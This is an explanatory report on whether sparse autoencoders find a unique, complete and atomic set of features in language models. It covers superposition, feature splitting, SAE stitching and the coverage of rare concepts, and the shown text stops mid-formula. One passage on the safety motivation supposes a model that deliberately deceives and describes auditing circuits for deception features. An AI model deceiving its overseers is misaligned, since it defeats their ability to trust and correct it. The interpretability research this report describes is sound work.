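# Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique, true set of features

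## Sparse autoencoders and what a canonical set of features would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long row of numbers called an activation vector. An SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few other vectors, chosen from a much longer list that it learns in training. Many entries on the list correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. Some researchers hoped SAEs would produce a single, complete list of the basic units that the network itself uses, rather than just a convenient description.

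In this report, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and it is what researchers want an SAE to find. A *latent* is one unit of a trained SAE, and it may or may not match a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that latents match the network's features.

### Why neurons proved poor units

The first candidates for basic units were neurons, the individual numbers in certain layers' activation vectors. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to one clear thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. In the Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such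 a neuron polysemantic, and its activity alone does not show which of the four is present.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

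The drawback is interference. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, they seldom occur together, and the network can filter out the faint signals. Large networks also have far more room than a two-dimensional example suggests. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

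Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two features in one neuron therefore lowers the loss even though nothing is in superposition. The team also trained models in which neurons typically activated one at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This persuaded them to stop trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead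 to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are built on the assumption that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this assumption, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that they work for some concepts. It reports good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one.

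The SAE's first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x, multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a constant vector b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The output f has one entry for each latent, and a latent is active on an input when its entry is above zero. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and their number, the dictionary size, usually far exceeds the length of x. The second half, the decoder, turns f back into an approximation of x:

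x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts both halves so as to make the following quantity small, averaged over a large sample of activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues):

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S(f) grows as the code becomes less sparse and λ sets the penalty's weight. With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes can reconstruct the same vector, so the penalty is essential for selecting among them.

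A two-dimensional example shows how an SAE can trade a little accuracy for a shorter description. Let x be (3.1, 4), and let the dictionary hold three decoder directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first latent to 3.1 and the second to 4 reproduces x exactly. Setting only the third latent, to 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.01. If the loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations, and λ is 0.1, training favors the approximate version because its loss is 0.51, compared with 0.71 for the exact one.

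Four ways of enforcing sparsity are common, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compare them:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of all activations, which drives weak ones to zero but also shrinks the ones that ought to be large.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest activations on each input and discards the rest.
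- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which its activation becomes zero, and charges for the number of active latents.

Researchers still use different methods. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which studies how multilingual models settle on an output language, uses JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama. Whatever the method, researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. The largest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 98,304 latents and an L0 of about 44.

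Training uses no labels and ignores what the network later does with the activation, so researchers can use those later effects as a separate check. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. They found only one of the 512 neurons with any Arabic among the twenty examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those twenty contained Arabic.

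Researchers mostly compare latents from different SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. For (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.96. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so 0.7 is a much closer match there than in two dimensions.

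The measure compares what two latents add to the reconstruction, not when they fire. In practice, latents that add similar things also seem to fire at similar times. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small and found that, among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents activated.

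### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). An experiment can refute any one of these properties without refuting the others. A toy network adapted from an example in their paper illustrates this.

Suppose the network represents the colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle) of a single object. The canonical dictionary has six latents, two of which are active for any object.

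Now suppose triangles are rare and the SAE has only five latents. Every training run returns the three colours, the circle and the square. The list is the same each time and none of its features can be divided, but it is incomplete, so the SAE represents a red triangle only as red.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has nine latents, and every training run learns one for each combination of color and shape, such as "blue square" or "red circle". This dictionary reconstructs every object perfectly and is the same in every run, but it is not atomic, because "blue square" is made of "blue" and "square".

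For uniqueness to fail alone, let colour vary continuously, with the network storing each hue as a point on a circle and all hues equally common. One run ends up with four colour latents a quarter-turn apart: red, lime, cyan and violet. Another run's four sit an eighth of a turn further round: orange, green, blue and pink. Either set can express any hue by mixing two neighbours, and because the circle looks the same from every angle, both have the same average loss. Orange is a mixture of red and lime, but red is just as much a mixture of orange and pink, so neither set consists of smaller parts than the other. (One could object that "atomic" has become a rather thin notion here. It means only that no more basic set is on offer.)

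Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, notes that the order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, so two dictionaries that differ only in order count as the same. The differences that matter are those where one dictionary has "cat" and "car" and another has "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Elhage and colleagues used that example to explain why not every function of the input should be called a feature, since the first pair looks like two features and the second looks like two mixtures.

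### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on their one-layer model. As the dictionaries grew, broad latents tended to give way to several narrower ones, a pattern they call feature splitting. To explain it, they conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary's size were unlimited. A smaller dictionary would represent roughly the same features with fewer, broader latents. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it might seem, because small and large SAEs describe the same true set of features at different levels of detail.

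The conjecture is hard to refute outright because no one can train a dictionary of unlimited size. It does suggest that dictionaries should eventually stabilize as they grow, with latents that already match true features staying the same while new latents capture the missing ones. Their largest dictionary had not reached that point, since rarer features were still appearing at 256 latents per neuron.

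The paper is more cautious than the phrase "true features" suggests. It is explicitly agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Its evidence for the view that models are composed of features comes from a second model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For a typical latent in the first model's dictionary, the best match in the second model's dictionary had an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the best match between neurons. This similarity is hard to explain if latents are mere artefacts of one model, but the two dictionaries are still far from being one shared list. Bricken and colleagues thought the weaker matches might reflect dictionaries that had split features differently, or models that had learned different features.

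They also thought that some features might be curved, many-dimensional families with no unique description as a finite number of directions, as with the colour circle above. In that case the question of how many features are correct may not be well posed, and splitting might simply continue. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. They suspected that the model did represent these combinations of word and context to some extent, but they could not rule out that the sparsity penalty had produced some of the latents by pushing the SAE too far towards sparse codes.

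Finding the sparsest code for an activation is computationally intractable in general, and the network is certainly not doing it. A stronger algorithm than an SAE might therefore recover structure in the activations that the network cannot use. Researchers chose SAEs partly because an SAE is built much like one of the network's own layers and so seemed less likely to recover such structure. This argument concerns which features could be the network's own, and it does not show that an SAE finds them.

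Some researchers still defend the conjecture. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger SAEs recover a growing share of a fixed set of atomic features. They test this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector.

Much of the interest in a canonical list of features comes from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive, and in 2022 they did not see how anyone could show this. Testing covers only the situations that testers think of. A list of every feature would allow claims about all the features at once, and might reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for. They expected the check to be more complicated than searching the list for "deceptive behaviour" and finding nothing, because a model that represents the world well will also represent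 deception, as it must to follow a crime novel. It would be more useful to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of internal computation that produce particular behaviours.

Such a check depends on all three parts of the definition. If the list is incomplete, it may lack the feature that matters. If its entries are not atomic, deception may be one component of a latent with a different label, and a search by label will miss it. If the list is not unique, two auditors who trained their SAEs separately could reach different verdicts on the same model.

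## Feature splitting: what happens to a latent when the dictionary grows

If a small dictionary is a coarse summary of the true features, a larger one should show what the summary left out. To find out, researchers train SAEs of different sizes on the same activations and compare them. A latent in the smaller SAE has split when it has no single counterpart in the larger one and several narrower latents divide up its inputs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that gives way to separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. The larger dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general. (In absorption, a related effect, the general latent survives but stays silent on some inputs where it should fire.)

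One way to detect splitting is to compare decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller SAE with the highest cosine similarity. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so a match proves little by itself. Some latents in the larger SAE also appeared in the smaller one. Others had almost nothing in common with their nearest neighbour, either in meaning or in when they fired, so they were new rather than split.

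Another way is to compare the latents' activations. A narrow latent fires on only a small part of a broad latent's tokens, which makes ordinary measures of similarity misleadingly low. Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 tokens and a narrow one fires on 10 of them, both always at strength 1. The cosine similarity between their activations is 10/√(100 × 10), or about 0.32. Bricken and colleagues therefore computed the similarity twice, once on the tokens where one latent fires and once on the tokens where the other does, and kept the larger value. In this example it is 1, because the two latents have equal activations on all 10 of the narrow one's tokens. They linked two latents when the value exceeded roughly 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram readable.

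### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as an email attachment, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model, a single latent seemed to fire on every token of such strings. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together covered those tokens.

One of the three latents responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. Both made largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent raised the probability of another digit much less. The researchers attributed this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is a sign that something other than a digit comes next. Treating digits separately would therefore help the network predict the next token, even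 in a random string.

The third latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that the latent might pick out base64 strings that encode ordinary text (ASCII). To check, the team decoded the strings that activated each of the three latents most strongly. Four base64 characters encode three characters of text, so a string cut in the wrong place decodes to nonsense. The team therefore searched for the substrings that yielded the most printable characters. The third latent's top examples contained encoded text, and none of the top examples for the other two did. The team had not been looking for this distinction, which counts in the method's favor. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more that were specific to base64.

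Their mathematics example is messier, because latents at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form those at the next, so the links between sizes did not form a tree. The smallest dictionary had three latents for technical writing, one of which fired on "the" in mathematical prose and favoured general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, related latents covered machine learning (favouring "dataset" and "classifier"), abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup"), and gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian"). The larger dictionaries also distinguished "the" from "a".

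The decoder directions showed the same grouping. On a two-dimensional map of the latents from all three dictionaries, with similar directions placed close together, the base64 latents and the Arabic latents each formed a tight cluster.

### Latent families in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is a very small test. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much larger SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, which split as the dictionary grew:

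| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The family grew about as fast as the number of live latents. But the researchers picked this one family as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how fast families typically grow.

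Growth also brought in new material. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no analogue among the neighbouring latents of the smallest one. (Leask and colleagues later developed SAE stitching, which swaps latents between SAEs, to separate new latents from split ones systematically.)

Similar directions alone do not show that latents split from the same latent in a smaller dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents closest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent in their largest SAE were for Alcatraz and the Presidio, followed by Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and then, further out, tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye. In general, latents with more closely related meanings seem to have more similar directions.

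### Fine features or combinations of general ones

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that small SAEs lump finer true features together, which is one reading of splitting, here called the fine-grained reading. It would explain why their small dictionaries contained latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents were odd because the network could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, so there was no reason to use this layer's capacity for it. But if the network has many features for "P" in different contexts, a small dictionary would combine them into one. The larger dictionaries did contain many "P" latents, with different effects on the network's predictions.

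Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, proposed the opposite, that the true features are general ones, such as "the token is 'the'", "this is mathematical prose" and "the topic is topology", and the fine latents are combinations of them. On this reading, a narrow SAE has room for the common pair "the" plus mathematics. A wider one also has room for rarer triples, such as "the" plus mathematics plus topology and "the" plus mathematics plus abstract algebra. Training for sparsity favors these combinations because one combined latent can replace two or three separate ones.

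Both readings predict that split latents will have similar directions. Suppose one latent is the sum of the directions for "the", mathematics and topology, and the other is the sum of those for "the", mathematics and algebra. If these four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 2/3, because they share two of their three components. On the fine-grained reading, the two latents are features in their own right, and their directions are similar because they affect later computation in similar ways. For example, both raise the probability of mathematical nouns. A similarity of 2/3 is therefore consistent with this reading too.

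The smaller SAE's latent is consistent with both readings. If it is the average of many such triples, each with a different topic, the topic parts largely cancel out, leaving a vector that points along "the" plus mathematics. Lumping fine features together would therefore produce nearly the same vector as combining two general ones. The merging of latents in the mathematics example fits the combination reading slightly better, because on that reading a latent for "the" in physics has two natural parents, but overlapping groups of fine features could also produce that pattern.

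Till suggested testing whether the directions add up. If "'the' in mathematical prose" is a combination, its direction should be roughly a weighted sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose, and similar sums should work for other words and subjects. The two component directions have to be found independently, for instance from latents that fire on other words in mathematics, because any vector is the sum of some pair of others. The difference between the directions for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics should also match the difference between those for "of" in mathematics and "of" in physics.

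Till also proposed penalizing decoder directions that are not at right angles to each other. If the true features are nearly orthogonal, the penalty should do little harm to reconstruction and should free latents for features that an ordinary SAE misses. A commenter on the post described a quick trial with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell modestly, from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0 (about 17 without the penalty and 18 with it). The commenter did not report whether the latents were the general features Till expected.

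A third test uses the network's outputs. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that if their model stored "the" and physics separately, the two would add their contributions to the score of each possible next token. A dedicated feature for the pair allows sharper predictions, because it can favour tokens that are likely only when both are present. Researchers could compare a fine latent's effect with the summed effects of its supposed parts, and a large mismatch would favour the fine-grained reading. The predictions in the mathematics example are not enough for this test, because adding separate effects would also produce a preference for "Lagrangian" after "the" in field theory.

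The broad latent can disappear even when the network has a broad feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in a dictionary that is optimal for the usual training objective, no latent fires only when another one does. Such a dictionary cannot contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs, even if the network represents both.

The amount of splitting also depends on what the SAE is trained to preserve. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output. The end-to-end SAEs had more nearly orthogonal latents in almost all cases, which the paper interprets as a sign of less splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) cites an extreme case in which an ordinary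 SAE devoted 593 latents to one direction and an end-to-end SAE devoted two. That direction accounted for more of the variation in the activations than any other, but it had no effect on what the network did beyond the first token position. At least some of the fine detail in an ordinary dictionary therefore comes from the training objective rather than from distinctions the network uses.

### Does splitting ever stop?

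Dorrell argues that the training objective does not, in general, give splitting a stopping point, although the fine-grained reading implies that splitting eventually stops. Suppose an activation is the sum of two decoder directions at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4. The L1 penalty is then 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent pointing in the direction of the activation reconstructs it equally well at strength 5, for a penalty of 5. As long as there are spare latents, adding this one lowers the penalty, and the same argument applies to every activation that uses two or more latents.

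Splitting ends when each ray has its own latent. A ray is a direction outward from a central point, which the decoder's constant term sets. Activations on the same ray can share a latent, so simple data need only a few. Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents to describe points arranged in a cross, and only four ever fired, one for each arm. A language model's activations are unlikely to fall on so few rays. If there are nearly as many rays as activations, the ideal dictionary would amount to a list of the training data.

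Trained SAEs may never reach that point. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on artificial features that vary continuously. When the points lay on a sphere, all at the same distance from the centre, the SAEs kept lowering their loss by using more latents, each covering a smaller part of the surface. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension.

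The encoder probably accounts for the difference. A latent fires when the activation's component along some direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, points at distance 1 activate it only if they lie within about 18 degrees of its direction, but points at distance 2 activate it from as far as 62 degrees away. No fixed threshold keeps the latent narrow at every distance. A commenter on Till's post had already objected that a one-layer encoder could not give each direction its own latent unless all the inputs had equal magnitude. Dorrell's result concerns the best possible code, whether or not a simple encoder can compute it.

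Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity the more realistic case, though they leave open what real SAEs do. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and a feature's loss falls as *n*^−β when it is given *n* latents. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of *N* latents covers a number of features proportional to *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the remaining latents subdivide those features. Their rough estimates, which for β come from hollow spheres, include α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. With these values, a tenfold larger dictionary covers only about five times as many features.

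To check this in real SAEs, they measured how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. If thousands of latents were representing a few continuous features, many would have neighbours with a similarity near 1. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few did. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined, the neighbours were dead. On Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, although some may have been duplicates.

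Whether the feature count keeps rising as the dictionary grows also depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likens counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. Its experiment used small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a penalty of 0.1 or a little more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. In a language model, nobody knows the correct number of features in advance, so nobody can check whether the count has levelled off in the right place.

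Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest a different stopping rule, which is to choose the SAE that allows the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of accuracy. Sparse codes are short because they list few latents, but a bigger dictionary makes each entry on the list longer, since it takes log₂ *D* bits to pick out one latent among *D*. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, at 7 bits per activation value, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activation takes 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token input takes about 2,006 by the same formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies two terms that the formula adds.)

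The rule also determines when a combination of properties should get its own latent. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. Describing which are present takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three exclusive ones ("only the first", "only the second", "both"), so splitting makes the description slightly longer, even though it lowers L0. If the two occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-latent description takes only 0.69 bits and is the shorter one. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest description used latents resembling pen strokes. The latents of denser SAEs resembled small fragments, and those of sparser SAEs resembled nearly whole digits.

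This gives a best dictionary size, but one that depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. It would match the network's own number of features only if the network happened to divide things up in the most economical way. If splitting has no natural end, the objective does not determine a correct size, and choosing one is like choosing the scale of a map. If splitting does end, the sign would be that additional latents stop firing or merely duplicate existing ones. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, 65% of latents were dead, but Templeton and colleagues did not take this as a sign that they had reached that point. They expected better training to reduce the share, thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features, and had no estimate of the total.

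Under the combination reading, the correct number of features could be smaller than the number of latents in today's largest dictionaries. Till argued that an SAE with exactly the correct number of latents would still be unlikely to recover those features, because it would use some latents for common combinations and have none left for the rarest features.

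## Completeness: what small dictionaries miss

A dictionary is most likely to miss the rarest features. Completeness requires every feature, but SAEs are trained for low average error, which a rare feature hardly affects. Suppose a feature accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it is present, but it is present on only one token in 100,000. An SAE without it would explain about a millionth less of the total variance.

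### Good reconstruction with features missing

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. The most common directions appeared in about one data point in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the data, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match how the data was made. All four explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

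The frequencies partly explain this result. In this setup, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. But rarity was not the only problem. When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK SAE still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Random directions lack the structure of real activations, so these percentages may not hold for language models.

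In real models, a few extreme activation values can inflate the share of variance an SAE explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that captures this direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains about 99.97% of the total. One dictionary in the paper explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

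Measures based on the model's predictions can overstate completeness just as much. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means the predictions are as bad as when the activation is set to zero, and 100% means they are as good as the original model's. But zeroing the activation damages predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

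### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues compared a small SAE with a larger one to find out what the small one lacks. In their method, SAE stitching, they add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already had, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

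Duplicate latents raise the error because they add the same component twice. Suppose an activation contains a question-mark component of strength 3, which the smaller SAE's punctuation latent already supplies. Adding the larger SAE's question-mark latent brings the total to 6, and the squared error rises from 0 to 9. Removing the punctuation latent when adding the question-mark latent fixes this.

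Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the team used the cosine similarity of decoder directions as a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after looking at how similarity related to the change in error. They then linked every pair of latents above the threshold. Latents connected by these links, directly or through others, form a group, and the team swapped whole groups at once. The punctuation latent, for instance, would come out as the latents for question marks, full stops and commas went in. (Some larger-SAE latents resemble several smaller ones at once, which suggests that they combine them.)

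The main experiments used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. Adding those 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The difference in error between the two SAEs is 18%, so the added latents account for roughly half of it.

One might object that any extra latents would help, since they allow the SAE to use more of them on each input. But adding latents with close matches tended to make the error worse, so extra activity is not enough by itself. Nor does ordinary variation between SAEs explain so many unmatched latents. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, compared with 57% here. (The unmatched remainder, or orphan latents, may be a further sign of missing features.)

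One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues compared the two SAEs' mean squared error on inputs where this latent fires and on inputs where it does not:

| SAE | Error when the latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
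| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on the "make sure" inputs, so these inputs are probably harder in general. But the smaller SAE's error rises twice as much, and the extra 0.296 is a rough measure of what it lacks there. The measure is rough because dozens of other latents fire on the same inputs, and the smaller SAE may lack some of those too. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern.

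Without the error measurements, the similarity threshold would be weak evidence that a latent is novel. A latent that is the equal sum of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, which is barely enough to count as a match. With three such directions, the similarity to each is only 0.58, so the latent counts as novel even if the smaller SAE already has a latent for every direction. Adding it to the smaller SAE should then raise the error, because those directions would be counted twice.

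The team gradually turned an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 by repeating the two operations, passing through sizes of 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144. At each stage they first added the novel latents one at a time, which lowered the error and raised L0. They then swapped the groups of reconstruction latents, which lowered L0 on average because the larger SAE uses fewer active latents for similar information. The paper reports that the swaps reduced the error on average in this sequence, but elsewhere it reports that they generally increase it. This inconsistency matters little here because the case for incompleteness rests on the effect of adding novel latents.

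The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. So the result is not specific to GPT-2 Small, although both models are small.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues checked coverage in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, by looking for particular concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

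Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not. The larger SAEs had latents for rarer elements that the smaller ones lacked. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern, with 100 to 200 concepts tested in each category.

In each of the three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

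Training a dictionary large enough to capture rare concepts would take a lot of compute. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with the dictionary size multiplied by the amount of data, so capturing a concept ten times rarer, which requires a dictionary about ten times larger, would take about a hundred times as much compute.

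Coverage was far from complete even in the largest SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. Better training might narrow the gap by making use of that SAE's dead latents. Gao and colleagues changed how the encoder is initialized and added a training term that uses dead latents to model the remaining error. Only 7% of the latents in their GPT-4 SAE were dead. That left about 15 million live latents, more than in the Claude SAE, which had twice as many latents in total.

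A dictionary can lack a latent for a concept and still capture it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the network itself represents the city that way, a separate latent for it would be convenient but would not be a basic unit. The borough count shows incompleteness only to the extent that the network has a separate feature for each borough. Stitching is better evidence of incompleteness because it measures whether adding a latent improves the reconstruction, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts should have one.

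### Could a large enough dictionary be complete?

These gaps do not show that every SAE must be incomplete. Stitching can reveal what a smaller SAE lacks compared with a larger one, but not whether the larger one has gaps of its own. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture concerns a dictionary of unlimited size, and it predicts gaps in small ones. Error that remains however many latents are added would be stronger evidence against it.

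There are some signs of this. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, the first doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by 18% and the last by only 6%. That could be ordinary diminishing returns. But when Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, it fitted substantially better with a constant floor that extra latents do not reduce. The floor depends on the number of active latents, *k*:

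floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

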